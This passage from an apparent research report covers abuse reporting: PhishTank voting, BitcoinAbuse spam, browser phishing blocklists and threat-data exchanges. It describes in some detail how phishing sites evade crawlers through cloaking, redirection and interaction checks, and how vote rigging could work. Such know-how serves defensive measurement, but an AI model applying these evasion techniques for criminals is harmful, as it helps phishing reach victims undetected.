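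Reports from victims were rarer. Among employees who had fallen for a simulated email and received no training page afterwards, 6% reported it immediately. A service that relies on victims' reports will therefore miss most successful attacks or learn of them late.

### Volunteers at PhishTank

PhishTank is a public website where volunteers submit the addresses of suspected phishing sites. Browser makers decide for themselves whether to warn about a reported site, whereas PhishTank lets registered users vote on whether it is phishing. Voters can examine the site, and they see others' votes only after casting their own, so early votes are less likely to sway later ones. Once enough voters agree, PhishTank publishes the verdict for security tools to use.

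Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, collected 200,908 submissions to PhishTank from February to September 2007, when the service was still new. 3,798 people submitted sites or voted, but two anti-phishing organisations supplied 62% of the submissions, and 25 moderators cast 74% of the 881,511 votes.

The participation followed a power law, a distribution in which a few very large values account for much of the total. Among users with at least 30 votes, the share who cast more than *x* votes was approximately

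(*x* ÷ 30)^−0.646

By this formula, about 23% of them cast more than 300 votes and about 5% cast more than 3,000. In such a system, one very active user who makes mistakes or stops taking part can affect the results more than hundreds of occasional users.

#### Errors and delays

Voters rejected 5,295 of 176,654 submissions, or 3%, mostly because they were ordinary spam or other kinds of scam. New users were much less reliable. Voters rejected 44% of submissions from people who had made one, 30% from people who had made two to ten, and 1.2% from the most active users.

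Voters could also be wrong, so the 3% is not a complete measure of error. PhishTank sometimes reversed a decision without keeping a public record, so Moore and Clayton checked the results repeatedly and found 42 reversals. In 39 of these, voters had wrongly classified a site as phishing, including 30 legitimate banking sites and the main eBay site. Twelve of the 42 original verdicts had been unanimous. The total number of errors must be higher, since the researchers could count only those that someone had challenged.

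Voters who often disagreed with others voted on the same submissions as each other almost ninety times as often as chance would predict. Moore and Clayton suspect that well-meaning users were making the same mistakes. Their method may explain part of this overlap, though. PhishTank did not publish individual votes, so Moore and Clayton counted a vote as doubtful whenever voters disagreed about the submission. People who voted on the same difficult submissions would all look unreliable, even if some were right.

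Voting was also slow. The median wait for a verdict was about 15 hours, and 24,254 sites went offline before voting finished. Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with a private company whose employees checked suspicious sites. For ordinary phishing sites that both received, PhishTank got the report 11 minutes earlier on average, but the company confirmed it after eight seconds and PhishTank about 16 hours later, because it had to wait for enough votes.

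Neither source was close to complete. Over four weeks, PhishTank identified 8,296 ordinary phishing sites and the company identified 8,730, but only 5,711 appeared in both lists. The company found many more domains used by the "rock-phish" gang, which sent each recipient a slightly different web address (1,003, against PhishTank's 586). PhishTank treated each new address as a separate case, so 893 volunteers cast 550,851 votes on this one gang's sites.

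#### How abusers could rig the votes

Moore and Clayton warn that phishers could vote "not phishing" on their own sites to keep them off the list, and that other attackers could try to discredit PhishTank by submitting legitimate sites and voting that they are phishing. They did not catch anyone doing either, but the "not spam" votes at the webmail provider were an attack of the same kind.

They considered several defences and found problems with each:

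| Defence | Problem |
|---|---|
| Limit how much each user can submit or vote | It would stop the most useful volunteers, and an attacker could register many accounts |
| Ignore users until they have voted correctly several times | An attacker could vote "phishing" on everything and be right 97% of the time |
| Ban users after a fixed number of errors | The most active submitter also had the most invalid submissions, 578 |
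| Ban users whose submissions are invalid more than 5% of the time | This would exclude 44% of submitters and 8,433 valid submissions |

PhishTank's developers said they already gave more weight to users with accurate records. This would help against careless users, but someone who votes "phishing" every time is 97% accurate. An attacker could do this for weeks with a simple program, then use that reputation to protect one important phishing site.

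A better reputation score would give little credit for easy answers and more for being right where others disagreed. An attacker could then build a reputation only by doing useful work, which takes more effort. Moore and Clayton recommend making a crowd's decisions hard to guess, and suggest that PhishTank rely on its moderators alone if it suspects an attack.

A crowd can outperform automated services even when participation is uneven. Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, studied Web of Trust, where users rate websites. Participation was also skewed there, but Web of Trust identified bad domains more comprehensively than three automated services.

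### Victims of cryptocurrency scams

BitcoinAbuse let anyone report a Bitcoin address that a criminal had used. The reporter entered the address, chose one of six types of abuse and described what had happened. Nobody checked the report before publication. Scam victims can often provide more information than any filter because they can describe the conversation and the payment. Others can also look for the address they reported.

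Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues (2024), in *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds*, collected 287,823 BitcoinAbuse reports on 92,151 addresses from 2017 to June 2023. Many reporters had not lost money, since nearly two thirds of the addresses had never received or sent any. Many reports were copies of threatening emails. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the service, because people who ignore a threat can still warn others about it.

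The researchers checked 43,693 reports and found that 22,777 (52%) did not describe abuse. These were mostly spam, either advertising services or meant to pollute the database. The 22,777 reports contained only 311 different texts, some of which appeared in thousands of reports.

The 52% cannot be applied to the whole database, because the researchers had labelled mostly large groups of similar descriptions. Someone who posts the same advertisement thousands of times is more likely to end up in such a group than a victim who writes an original account. The 22,777 are at least 8% of all the reports, so the true share is higher than that.

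Spam can distort estimates of how common each crime is, even when it makes up a modest share of the whole database. Among the checked reports, spam and other irrelevant texts made up 98% of the "Bitcoin tumbler" category (services that hide where coins came from), 91% of "darknet market" and 75% of "ransomware" (malicious software that locks a victim's files).

#### Wrong categories and wrong addresses

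Reporters identified some kinds of abuse well. In the "sextortion" category, which covers threats to release sexual material unless the victim pays, 97.4% of 7,766 reports were correct. But 22% of the reports filed as ransomware were about sextortion. Gomez and colleagues suspect that some people chose "ransomware" because it was the first option on the list.

The form also caused errors. In the broad "blackmail scam" category, 92% of the checked reports concerned sextortion, and about a fifth of these were filed before the site added a separate sextortion category. Reports of investment scams and fake giveaways often ended up under "other" because the form had no category for them. A service can reduce these errors by letting people describe what happened and assigning the category itself. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 categorize 199 reports from another service, 87% of its labels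 were correct.

Some reports name the wrong address, and assigning categories doesn't solve that problem. Some victims traced their stolen money from one Bitcoin address to the next and reported an address where it ended up, which could belong to a cryptocurrency exchange. Among 1,014 reported addresses that an existing database could identify, 43 were internal addresses of exchanges and similar businesses. Spammers also posted on well-known exchange addresses, probably because victims often looked there.

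Anyone who used the reported addresses as a blocklist would block payments from innocent customers. The researchers advise victims to report only the address they paid and to leave the tracing to experts.

#### The effect of checking reports

Scam Tracker, run by the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, checks reports by hand and discards invalid ones. Gomez and colleagues labelled 200 of its cryptocurrency reports and found that eight (4%) did not describe abuse. In a sample of 175 BitcoinAbuse descriptions from different years and categories, 18% did not describe abuse. Checking probably explains much of the difference, but Scam Tracker may also attract fewer spammers because it is unlikely to publish their advertisements.

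Scam Tracker's reports also concerned different crimes. Half of the 200 were about investment scams, while sextortion dominated BitcoinAbuse. Neither service shows how common each crime is, because only a minority of fraud victims report, and those who do choose different services. An AI operator that receives few reports of a certain kind of fraud can't conclude that it is rare.

### When crowds are reliable

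The figures for the four crowds are hard to compare, because each measures something different.

| Who reports | How reports are combined | Precision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail users | Spam rate per sender | Unknown | Rate updated daily |
| Employees (Lain and colleagues) | Software checks, then IT staff | 68%, but about 18% for real mail | 10% of reports within five minutes |
| PhishTank volunteers (Moore and Clayton) | Votes | 97% of submissions confirmed | Median of 15 hours to a verdict |
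| BitcoinAbuse reporters (Gomez and colleagues) | None, every report published | At most 92%, and 48% in a skewed sample | Unknown |

PhishTank's 97% looks best, but it depends heavily on the two organisations that supplied most of the submissions. The employees' 18% reflects many reports of harmless mail from people who were unsure, which is what the company wanted. The employees may well have been the most useful of the four groups, judged by how much real phishing their reports could have stopped and how soon.

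Most people who see abuse don't report it, so abuse is more likely to be reported when it reaches many people. If each recipient has a 9.4% chance of reporting a phishing email, as in the company's experiment, and people decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 63% for an email sent to ten people and above 99% for one sent to 50. Several reports about the same message are also better evidence than one, unless one person controls all the reporters or they are all making the same mistake.

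Criminals can avoid this by making each message different, as the rock-phish gang did with its web addresses. AI models make it easy to vary the whole text, so a service may need to group reports by features that are harder to change, such as the payment address.

A reporter's past record helps a service judge new reports only when that person or organization reports often. PhishTank could follow its most active volunteers through thousands of votes, and hotlines such as Point de Contact build up a similar history with the platforms they notify. But most employees reported a handful of emails at most, and a scam victim may report only once. For these people, a service has to judge the report itself, for example by asking for the original message or proof of payment. A service that gave weight only to reporters with a long record would ignore most victims and might still trust an attacker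 who had patiently built one up.

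## Browser warnings against phishing sites

PhishTank's volunteers needed a median of about 15 hours to reach a verdict, which is too slow for a browser warning. Google and Microsoft use automated checks instead, and can list a simple phishing site within one to three hours of a report. Criminals evade these checks by showing the checking software a harmless page, and many phishing sites disappear before any list includes them. Most of the evidence is about how many phishing sites the lists include and how quickly they add them. There is little evidence about wrongful warnings, because researchers usually started from sites they knew to be fraudulent.

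### How a site gets onto a list

Google Safe Browsing supplies the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, and Microsoft SmartScreen supplies those in Edge. These browsers account for about 93% of browser use, according to *ReDence*. A site usually gets onto a list in four steps:

1. Someone reports a web address, or the company finds it in spam, web traffic or other data.
2. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, loads the page.
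3. Software judges whether the page is phishing, and the company adds the address to its list if so.
4. When a user tries to open the address, the browser finds it on the list and shows a warning in place of the site.

In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) call the first step discovery and the next two detection. A report that contains only a web address helps with discovery, but the crawler still has to retrieve the phishing page itself.

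Chrome also examines pages on the user's device. According to *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, an analysis of Chrome's source code, the results feed into the Safe Browsing list, which helps protect users of other browsers.

The last step can also add a delay. For years, Chrome checked addresses against a copy of the list on the user's device, and Google updated that copy only every 30 to 60 minutes. In December 2019, Google began offering real-time checks to users who opted in. In 2024 it made them part of Chrome's standard protection, and Sheena Vasani of *The Verge* reported that Google expected this to block 25% more phishing attempts.

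### Cloaking

Many criminals build their sites with a phishing kit, ready-made software that imitates a brand's login page. Kits often include a filter that checks each visitor to select which page to send, a technique called cloaking.

Suppose Google's crawler visits a newly reported phishing site that filters its visitors. The filter recognises the crawler's IP address as belonging to a security company and returns an error message. A victim who follows the same link from a phone gets the fake login page. Because the crawler found nothing wrong, Google may not add the site to its blocklist even if many people report it.

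A filter can also select visitors by country, device type, browser type, or whether their browser runs JavaScript. In the talk *Wild Wild Phish*, Doupé said researchers had found 2,300 filter files in phishing kits, containing 1.5 million rules in total. The share of phishing sites with filters that rely on JavaScript rose from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019.

Criminals often combine cloaking with redirection. The link in the email leads to an address that forwards the victim to the phishing site. One site can have many such links, so blocklisting one leaves the others working.

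### Tests with planted phishing sites

In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019) built a system to test how well browser blocklists cope with cloaking. With PayPal's permission, they put up 2,380 harmless imitations of its website on new .com domains. Each site used one of six filter settings, one of which admitted all visitors. They reported the sites to ten anti-phishing organisations and recorded when browsers began to show warnings.

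Doupé, a co-author, gives the results of the main round in mid-2018:

| | Sites that crawlers managed to load | Sites that any browser blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cloaking | 97.4% | 49.4% | 126 minutes |
| With cloaking | 61.4% | 23.0% | 238 minutes |

Cloaking roughly halved coverage and added almost two hours to the delay. No list included the sites that showed their phishing page only to phones. Phone versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox showed no warnings because of a bug that Google later fixed.

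Coverage of uncloaked sites looks surprisingly low, given that crawlers loaded nearly all of them. One reason is that the researchers reported each site to only one organisation. If that organisation did not share the address, Google or Microsoft might never have discovered the site, so the experiment could not separate poor discovery from poor detection.

*PhishTime* was a follow-up designed to separate them. The researchers first examined 4,393 addresses of real phishing sites that imitated PayPal and reported any that the lists had missed. Of the 183 that stayed off the lists for more than two hours, at least 146 used cloaking and 177 used redirection. Criminals took down or lost 96 of the 183 before any list included them.

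The researchers then copied these techniques in 2,862 harmless sites, which they put up in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020. They reported most of the sites directly to Google and to five other bodies, including the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects phishing reports from banks, security companies and others. Each site stayed up for a week while the researchers checked it in six desktop browsers at least every ten minutes.

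| Type of test site | Safe Browsing, desktop | SmartScreen, desktop | Chrome and Safari on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 92.9%, after 57 minutes | 93.2%, after 2 h 48 min | 57.8% |
| Phishing page for phones only | 100%, after 55 minutes | 100%, after 2 h 39 min | 0% |
| Redirection and cloaking combined | 84.3%, after 2 h 43 min | 86.6%, after 10 h 1 min | 9.3% |
| Visitor must move the mouse | 0% | 0% | 0% |

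The percentages are coverage, and the times are median delays for the sites that reached a list. Excluding the third round, coverage of sites without evasion was close to 100%. In that round, it fell to 64.8% on Safe Browsing. The researchers traced this mainly to a fault in PayPal's system for checking reported sites, which PayPal then repaired. The fault had a large effect even though the researchers had also reported every site directly to Google.

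Safe Browsing had listed every one of the phone-only phishing sites within the week, but Chrome and Safari users on phones, the only people who could see the phishing pages, got no warning. Google acknowledged the problem and said it was working on it.

No browser blocked phishing sites that waited for the visitor to move the mouse or click a button in a pop-up window. SmartScreen flagged 42.6% of sites that began with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to prove that the visitor is human, but only because it misclassified the puzzle's scrambled code as malicious software. Each technique relies on crawlers loading a page and leaving, whereas people interact with it. Doupé reports a later test of 150 such sites, in which Chrome and Opera blocked none and Edge blocked 21.

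These tests probably overstate how well the lists handle ordinary phishing in one respect, because the researchers could use a reporting channel at Google that was not open to the public. They probably understate it in another, because the researchers sent no spam and had no victims, so the companies could not discover the sites from mail or web traffic as they might discover real ones. The APWG has proposed a permanent programme of such tests, and argues in *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* that evasion techniques used by a few gangs can quickly become universal.

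### Reports that include evidence

A person who reports a phishing site has usually seen the page that the crawler cannot see. In 2019, Google released a browser extension that lets people send a screenshot, the page's code and the chain of redirects along with the address. *PhishTime* tested the extension on two groups of 54 sites, which the researchers had put up and opened only to visitors from the United States. They reported one group through Google's ordinary form and the other through the extension.

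Safe Browsing listed 20.4% of the sites reported by address alone and 90.7% of those reported with evidence. The median delay was 38 minutes for the first group and more than ten hours for the second, but this does not show that evidence slows listing, because the medians leave out sites that were never listed. Reports by address alone quickly led to a few listings and then to none after about four hours, while reports with evidence had caught up by the fifth hour and kept producing listings for most of a day.

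The researchers ran this comparison only once, and it doesn't show whether Google used the screenshots themselves or simply sent its crawlers back more often. The sites reported with evidence received about three times as many crawler visits as those reported without it. The researchers also suggest that evidence could help filter out false reports, since a screenshot and page code are harder to fake than an address alone.

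An AI operator that receives only an indicator is in a similar position to a crawler that has only a web address. However, cloaking in the strict sense is harder for the operator's customers, because the operator processes the same requests that the model answers.

### Victims before the warning

Planted sites have no victims, so they cannot show how much harm a delay causes. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures this harm using traffic to real phishing sites. Many phishing pages load images or code from the website they imitate, which lets the real company see who is visiting the fake. Working with a large financial company, the researchers analysed traffic to 404,628 phishing addresses from October 2018 to September 2019. They counted a customer as compromised if a criminal later entered the customer's account or made a fraudulent transaction from it.

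The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. It was detected almost nine hours after the first visit, when the site had already received 63% of its compromised visitors. Detection here means that the address appeared in the APWG's data or the company's own, not that browsers had begun to warn about it.

Browser warnings then took several hours to reach their full effect:

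| Time after detection | Effectiveness of the attack, compared with just before detection |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 2 hours | 44% |
| 7 hours or more | 10% or less |

The remaining 37% of victims fell for the attack after detection, so the warnings did not save them. The researchers could not count the people who saw a warning and turned back, because those people never loaded the page. Browsers could have saved roughly an additional 37% by warning everyone at the moment of detection. Saving the other 63% would have required earlier detection.

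The method covered about 39% of the known phishing hostnames that targeted this company. It could not detect sites that stored their own copies of all the images, and the criminals behind those sites may have been more careful in other ways too.

### How many real phishing sites Google lists

Safe Browsing's coverage looks much lower in recent data. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, collected 286,237 phishing addresses from the APWG over five months and visited each one every 30 minutes until it stayed offline. The median site lasted 5.46 hours, but the average was 54 hours because a minority survived for weeks. These times start when the APWG listed the address, so they exclude any time the site was active before that.

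The researchers also downloaded Safe Browsing's list during the same months and found 52,696 of the APWG's addresses on it, or 18.4%. That includes addresses Google listed after the site had gone. The figure doesn't measure the share of phishing visits Chrome blocked, because Chrome's on-device check can warn about a page that isn't on the list, and a list can block many visits with few entries if it contains the busiest sites. Seven other lists did worse, and the best of them, OpenPhish, contained about 6% of the addresses.

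Lee and colleagues suggest that Google missed so many sites because it is not a member of the APWG and lacks its data. This is hard to reconcile with *PhishTime*, in which Safe Browsing listed 98.1% of the test sites that researchers had reported only to the APWG. Data sharing may have changed since 2019, but Google may also have missed sites because they were short-lived. The test sites stayed up for a week, whereas half of the real ones disappeared within about five and a half hours, and a crawler cannot check a site that is already offline.

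The paper reports that 83.93% of phishing sites were offline before Safe Browsing detected them. Elsewhere, it appears to get this figure by counting the sites that went offline within 108.7 hours, Safe Browsing's average detection time. The median detection time was only 5.8 hours, so the figure doesn't mean that 84% of Google's listings came too late.

The researchers also found that sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median lifespan of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for those that changed once. They conclude that changing the page helps a site survive. But their crawler visited every 30 minutes, so a site had to survive at least two days for the crawler to record 100 changes. Some sites may therefore have more recorded changes because they survived longer, and the comparison cannot show how much the changes helped.

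Lee and colleagues sent their findings to Google but do not mention a reply. According to Vasani, Google says real-time checks address the delay in updating the copies of the blocklist on users' devices. Those checks cannot help with a site that Google hasn't discovered or one whose cloaking has deceived its crawler.

Measured delays also depend heavily on when researchers start counting. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) measured the time from registration to first listing for 690,502 phishing domains. The median was 16.3 days for domains that criminals had registered themselves. This delay is a poor measure of how long victims were exposed, because a criminal may leave a domain unused for most of that time. It shows how long a registrar, the company that sells the domain, might have to notice a suspicious customer.

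### How much reporting adds

In the *ReDence* test, which covers October 2026, the researchers' system examined 552,809 websites that had recently obtained a security certificate, which most sites need for an encrypted connection. It flagged 4,054 of them. The researchers checked these by hand, rejected 12, and reported the remaining 4,042 as scam sites to four protection services: Safe Browsing, SmartScreen and two popular browser extensions.

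| Service | Coverage when the researchers found the site | Coverage within seven days | Increase, in sites | Sites where the service confirmed that the report helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% | about 675 | 83 |
| SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% | about 651 | 74 |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% | about 905 | 118 |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% | about 1,051 | 137 |

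The reports do not account for the whole increase. The sites were new when the researchers found them, so the services had little time to list them before then, and some would have listed them during the following week anyway. Other people may also have reported the same sites. To separate these causes, the researchers would have had to leave a random group of sites unreported for comparison, but they reported every site at once to protect users.

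The four services acknowledged that reports had helped identify 412 sites, about 10% of the total. For each service, confirmed cases make up between 11% and 13% of the increase. These figures are a lower limit, and the real contribution may be much larger, because a service that acts on a report doesn't have to say so. Hosting companies' confirmations account for more of the change. The share of sites that were offline rose from 17.7% to 41.3%, or by about 950 sites, and these companies credited 583 removals to the reports.

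The lists also detected some kinds of fraud much better than others. When the researchers found the sites, at least one service already covered 61.2% of those that tried to steal passwords, but only 17.4% of other scams, such as fake shops and bogus investment sites. Fake shops are harder for software to recognise because they may not imitate any particular brand. Among sites that Safe Browsing added later, the median delay was about 30 hours for bank impersonation and 96 hours for online shopping scams.

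These figures may slightly overstate Safe Browsing's performance, since the researchers turned on Chrome's optional "Enhanced protection". Their sample also includes only sites that their system could recognise. They checked 2,000 sites that the system had classified as harmless and found one scam. At that rate, the system would have missed roughly 270 scams, although a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

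### Latency compared with lifespan

A list can be perfectly accurate and still prevent very little harm. Suppose that victims arrive at a steady rate throughout a site's life and that everyone obeys the warning. Then, if the delay is shorter than the lifespan,

share of victims protected = coverage × (1 − delay ÷ lifespan)

If the delay is longer than the lifespan, the list protects nobody. The formula doesn't include precision. The table shows the formula's results for a list with 100% coverage and no errors, using the median lifespan of 5.5 hours and the average of 54 hours from *7 Days Later*, and the average attack length of 21 hours from *Sunrise to Sunset*.

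| Delay before the warning | Site lasts 5.5 hours | Site lasts 21 hours | Site lasts 54 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| 3 hours | 45% | 86% | 94% |
| 9 hours | 0% | 57% | 83% |
| 24 hours | 0% | 0% | 56% |

Safe Browsing listed uncloaked test sites in about an hour, which would be fast enough to protect most people even from a short-lived site. When criminals combined redirection and cloaking, the typical delay was about three hours, and at that speed the list would protect fewer than half. A criminal who plans to abandon a site the same day therefore needs cloaking to delay detection for only a few hours.

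Actual results are probably worse than the table suggests, because victims do not arrive at a steady rate. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, detection came after about 41% of the average attack's duration, but 63% of the compromised visitors had arrived by then. Part of the difference is because warnings kept later visitors away. The rest is probably because criminals send many emails at the start and people tend to open them within hours.

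Low coverage does less damage than the number of missed sites implies, because a few attacks cause most of the harm. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the people who visited phishing pages, and some stayed online for as long as nine months. A list that caught only those attacks, even a day late, could prevent more harm than one that quickly caught hundreds of small ones. Lee and colleagues found that sites on Google's list had a median lifespan of 7.86 hours, compared with 2.67 hours for the others. They take this as a sign that Google prioritises sites with more impact, but Google also has more time to find sites that stay online longer.

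The lifespan of an abusive account at an AI operator is the time until the abuser moves to another account, so even a ban within hours may come too late.

Detecting a phishing site late can still limit the damage from earlier visits. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.19 days after a victim's visit, although some came within an hour. The financial company could identify many of the customers who had visited a phishing page, and it used this delay to secure tens of thousands of accounts.

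## Exchanges of threat data between companies

In a threat exchange, every member can report abuse and use what the others report, whereas Google and Microsoft each decide what goes on their own lists of phishing sites. Companies join because each mostly notices attacks on itself, and a machine that attacks one company may attack another later the same day. Exchanges help somewhat, mainly as a source of clues. Blocking everything on a shared list would turn away too many innocent people, and most lists have so few entries in common that it is hard to tell how good any of them are.

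### What companies exchange, and how

Most shared data consists of indicators such as IP addresses, domains and file hashes. A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so two companies can check whether they have received the same malicious file without sending it to each other. IP addresses and domains go out of date when they pass to new users. Because a malicious file stays malicious, its hash does not go out of date, but attackers can get a new hash by changing the file slightly.

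Companies also share descriptions of attackers' methods. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who opens a malicious PDF. The PDF downloads a program that contacts the attacker's server, breaks into a database through a known software flaw and copies the data. The victim can share the server's address and the method used to break into the database. The method remains useful to know after the attacker moves to another server.

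*A different cup of TI?* sorts the sources of such data ("TI" stands for threat intelligence) by how companies get them:

- Open feeds are free public lists, such as those of AlienVault and Abuse.ch.
- Paid feeds come from security companies, which also write reports on particular groups of attackers. Leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year in 2020, though one customer had negotiated a price down to a tenth of what the vendor first asked.
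- Sharing groups exchange their members' data without payment. Some industries have a formal centre for this, called an ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center). Other groups use MISP, a free program for sharing threat data, or Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform with hundreds of member organisations.

Companies usually combine these. In a 2019 survey, network defenders used 7.7 sources on average.

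### Google's test of an exchange

In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016) estimated how much companies could gain from an exchange by treating six Google services as separate members. They built the exchange, called Babel, from two weeks of Google's abuse records in April 2015. They did not expect data from ThreatExchange and its competitors to be representative, because those exchanges were new and mostly invitation-only.

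The six services had recorded spam sent to Gmail, automated account registrations, fake likes and subscriptions on YouTube, spam comments, failed CAPTCHAs and websites that spread malware. The services recorded abuse differently (Gmail classified messages, for example, while YouTube classified accounts), so Babel linked every report to an IP address. Each record gave the service, the address, the date, the amount of traffic and the share the service considered abusive. Babel contained 45 million addresses, about eight million of them active on a typical day.

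For each pair of services, the researchers calculated how much of one service's abuse came from addresses that the other had flagged on the same day. Only 6% of addresses attacked two or more services within a day, but they produced 5% to 43% of the abuse at each service. On average, a service could have caught 14% of its abuse with the others' data. The table shows the most useful outside source for each kind of abuse.

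| Abuse to catch | Most useful other service | Caught, using all its flagged addresses | Caught, using only addresses with at least 90% abusive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Failed CAPTCHAs | 43% | 10% |
| Spam comments | Fake YouTube activity | 14% | 1% |
| Failed CAPTCHAs | Gmail spam | 13% | 10% |
| Fake YouTube activity | Spam comments | 10% | 3% |
| Malware sites | Gmail spam | 7% | 2% |
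| Gmail spam | Failed CAPTCHAs | 5% | 2% |

The 43% overlap is much higher than the rest, probably because Google uses CAPTCHAs to protect account registration. A program that fails a CAPTCHA and then opens an account may appear in both sets of records, so part of the overlap may be the same attack counted twice. Failing a CAPTCHA is also weak evidence, since many people fail them.

One reason for the modest gains is that criminals specialise. Networks in India created the most fake accounts, those in Russia concentrated on fake YouTube activity, and those in the United States hosted the most malware. Even people who opened fake accounts rarely seemed to use the same machines to post spam from those accounts. Thomas and colleagues suspect that some criminals only create accounts to sell to others.

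#### Innocent traffic

About 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic, mostly because several people shared them. If Google's registration system had blocked every address that another service flagged, it would have turned away 6% to 16% of legitimate new users, depending on which service supplied the list. YouTube would have lost up to 5% of its legitimate likes and subscriptions.

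Thomas and colleagues call these figures upper bounds, because some of the seemingly legitimate traffic may have been abuse that Google missed. However, their calculation left out every address that the receiving service had flagged itself, along with any innocent people using those addresses.

Blocking only the most active 1% of addresses would not have solved the problem. These addresses produced 48% to 82% of the abuse, depending on the service, but were even less likely than the others to be purely abusive. The researchers recommend that a service use shared data as one signal among many in its own detection software. They expect the most benefit for new services with immature defences, which could include many AI operators.

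#### How far the result applies

Babel is probably a favourable test of sharing in one respect, because it counted an overlap whenever two services recorded the same address on the same day, even if the warning would have come after the attack. Two thirds of the addresses were abusive on only one day of the two weeks, so an exchange that passed on its data a day late would have lost much of the benefit. Large spam servers were the exception, as about half of the most active 1% sent spam every day.

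In another respect, Google's services may be an unfavourable test case for sharing threat data, because they already had good defences and attackers who wanted to avoid detection had reason not to use the same machine against several of them. Companies with weaker defences might find more overlap in the machines attacking them, but that overlap would be harder to interpret because each company has its own rules. For example, one social network may treat five new accounts in a short time as an attack, while another may treat them as normal for a mobile connection.

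### How little the feeds have in common

Researchers have also compared the feeds that companies use. In *Paint It Black* (2014), Kührer, Rossow and Holz checked public and commercial malware lists against the domains of major malware families and found the low coverage mentioned earlier.

Li and colleagues compared threat lists, including some from ThreatExchange and a paid service that combines more than a hundred sources. Over almost eight months, the largest list of scanning machines contained 425,967 addresses and the smallest 1,572, but the larger lists were not consistently faster or more accurate. More than a tenth of the scanners on one small ThreatExchange list appeared there before they reached the researchers' network telescope. The researchers had studied most of the same lists in 2016, and the overlaps between them had barely changed by 2018.

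File hashes overlapped even less. Facebook's malware feed contained 944,257 hashes, and fewer than one in 10,000 appeared in any of the seven other hash feeds. The feeds would probably overlap more if they were all recording the same popular malware.

Expensive threat feeds can overlap very little, even when they cover the same attackers. *A different cup of TI?* drew on six years of data from two leading vendors, which the team accessed through one researcher's internship at an organisation that subscribed to both. The vendors claimed to track 22 of the same groups of attackers. On average, their feeds shared 2.8% of the IP addresses for these groups, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes. The highest overlap in IP addresses for any one group was 21%.

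The researchers made the test generous by treating an indicator as valid for 360 days. They may still have missed some overlap, because vendors give the same group different names and they had to match these names using a public list. Fewer than 1% of the paid indicators appeared in any of four open feeds.

### Two explanations for low overlap

One explanation is that each feed is accurate but sees only a small part of the abuse. The other is that the feeds contain many errors, which rarely coincide. The size of the overlap cannot settle the matter. If two lists choose their entries independently and do not make the same mistakes, then

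share of list A that is also on list B = precision of A × coverage of B

If 4% of the entries on list A also appear on list B, it could be that everything on list A is abusive and list B contains 4% of all abuse. It could also be that only 8% of list A is abusive and list B contains half of all abuse. Researchers have to check the entries against another source to distinguish between these explanations.

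The first explanation fits scanning machines well. Most addresses on the scan lists that Li and colleagues studied appeared on only one list, but 85% of all the addresses had also contacted the network telescope. Most entries were therefore correct, and the lists overlapped little because each contained only a small fraction of all scanners.

Facebook's hashes are harder to judge. Li and colleagues looked up a sample of 80,000 on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with more than 70 antivirus programs. For 12% of the hashes, at least one program had flagged the file as malicious. Another 50% were in VirusTotal's records, but no program had flagged them, and the remaining 37% were not in its records. In a large malware feed from the paid service, over 99% had been flagged by at least one program.

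Li and colleagues suggest that members of ThreatExchange face attacks that antivirus companies rarely see, such as malicious browser extensions that target Facebook. Another possibility is that most of Facebook's entries were wrong, but only about a thousand of the 944,257 hashes belonged to well-known legitimate software, so the feed contained few obvious mistakes.

Nobody has run such a check on the two expensive feeds. If all their entries were correct and independently chosen, the formula would give a rough idea of their coverage. In a comparison of five months of data, 13% of the smaller feed's indicators also appeared in the larger one, which was about ten times the size. On those assumptions, the larger feed contained about 13% of the relevant indicators and the smaller one about 1.3%. The true coverage may be higher, because vendors have different customers and see different victims,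 so their choices are not independent.

If their entries are correct, two feeds that share almost nothing add a lot to each other, so low overlap is a reason to buy a second feed. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. It credits the public reports of leading security companies with 29.6 percentage points of coverage and suggests that paid feeds would add little more, because the two feeds in the 2020 study overlapped so little.

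High overlap between feeds doesn't guarantee quality, because feeds may copy entries that only one person has checked. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined 1,853 public collections of YARA rules, which describe patterns that identify malicious files. Only about 94,400 of the 8.4 million rules in them were distinct.

#### Free lists and real traffic

*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* compared three free lists of dangerous domains with a week of lookups by users of a US research and education network. Two of the lists, from AlienVault's Open Threat Exchange and a project called HaGeZi, had 2,009 domains in common, but users looked up only three of them that week.

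Of 1.79 million different domain names that users looked up, HaGeZi's list would have blocked 2,907, a malware list from a university in Toulouse 236, and AlienVault's list of phishing and scam domains 27. A network using HaGeZi's list would therefore have blocked over a hundred times as many of these names as one using AlienVault's.

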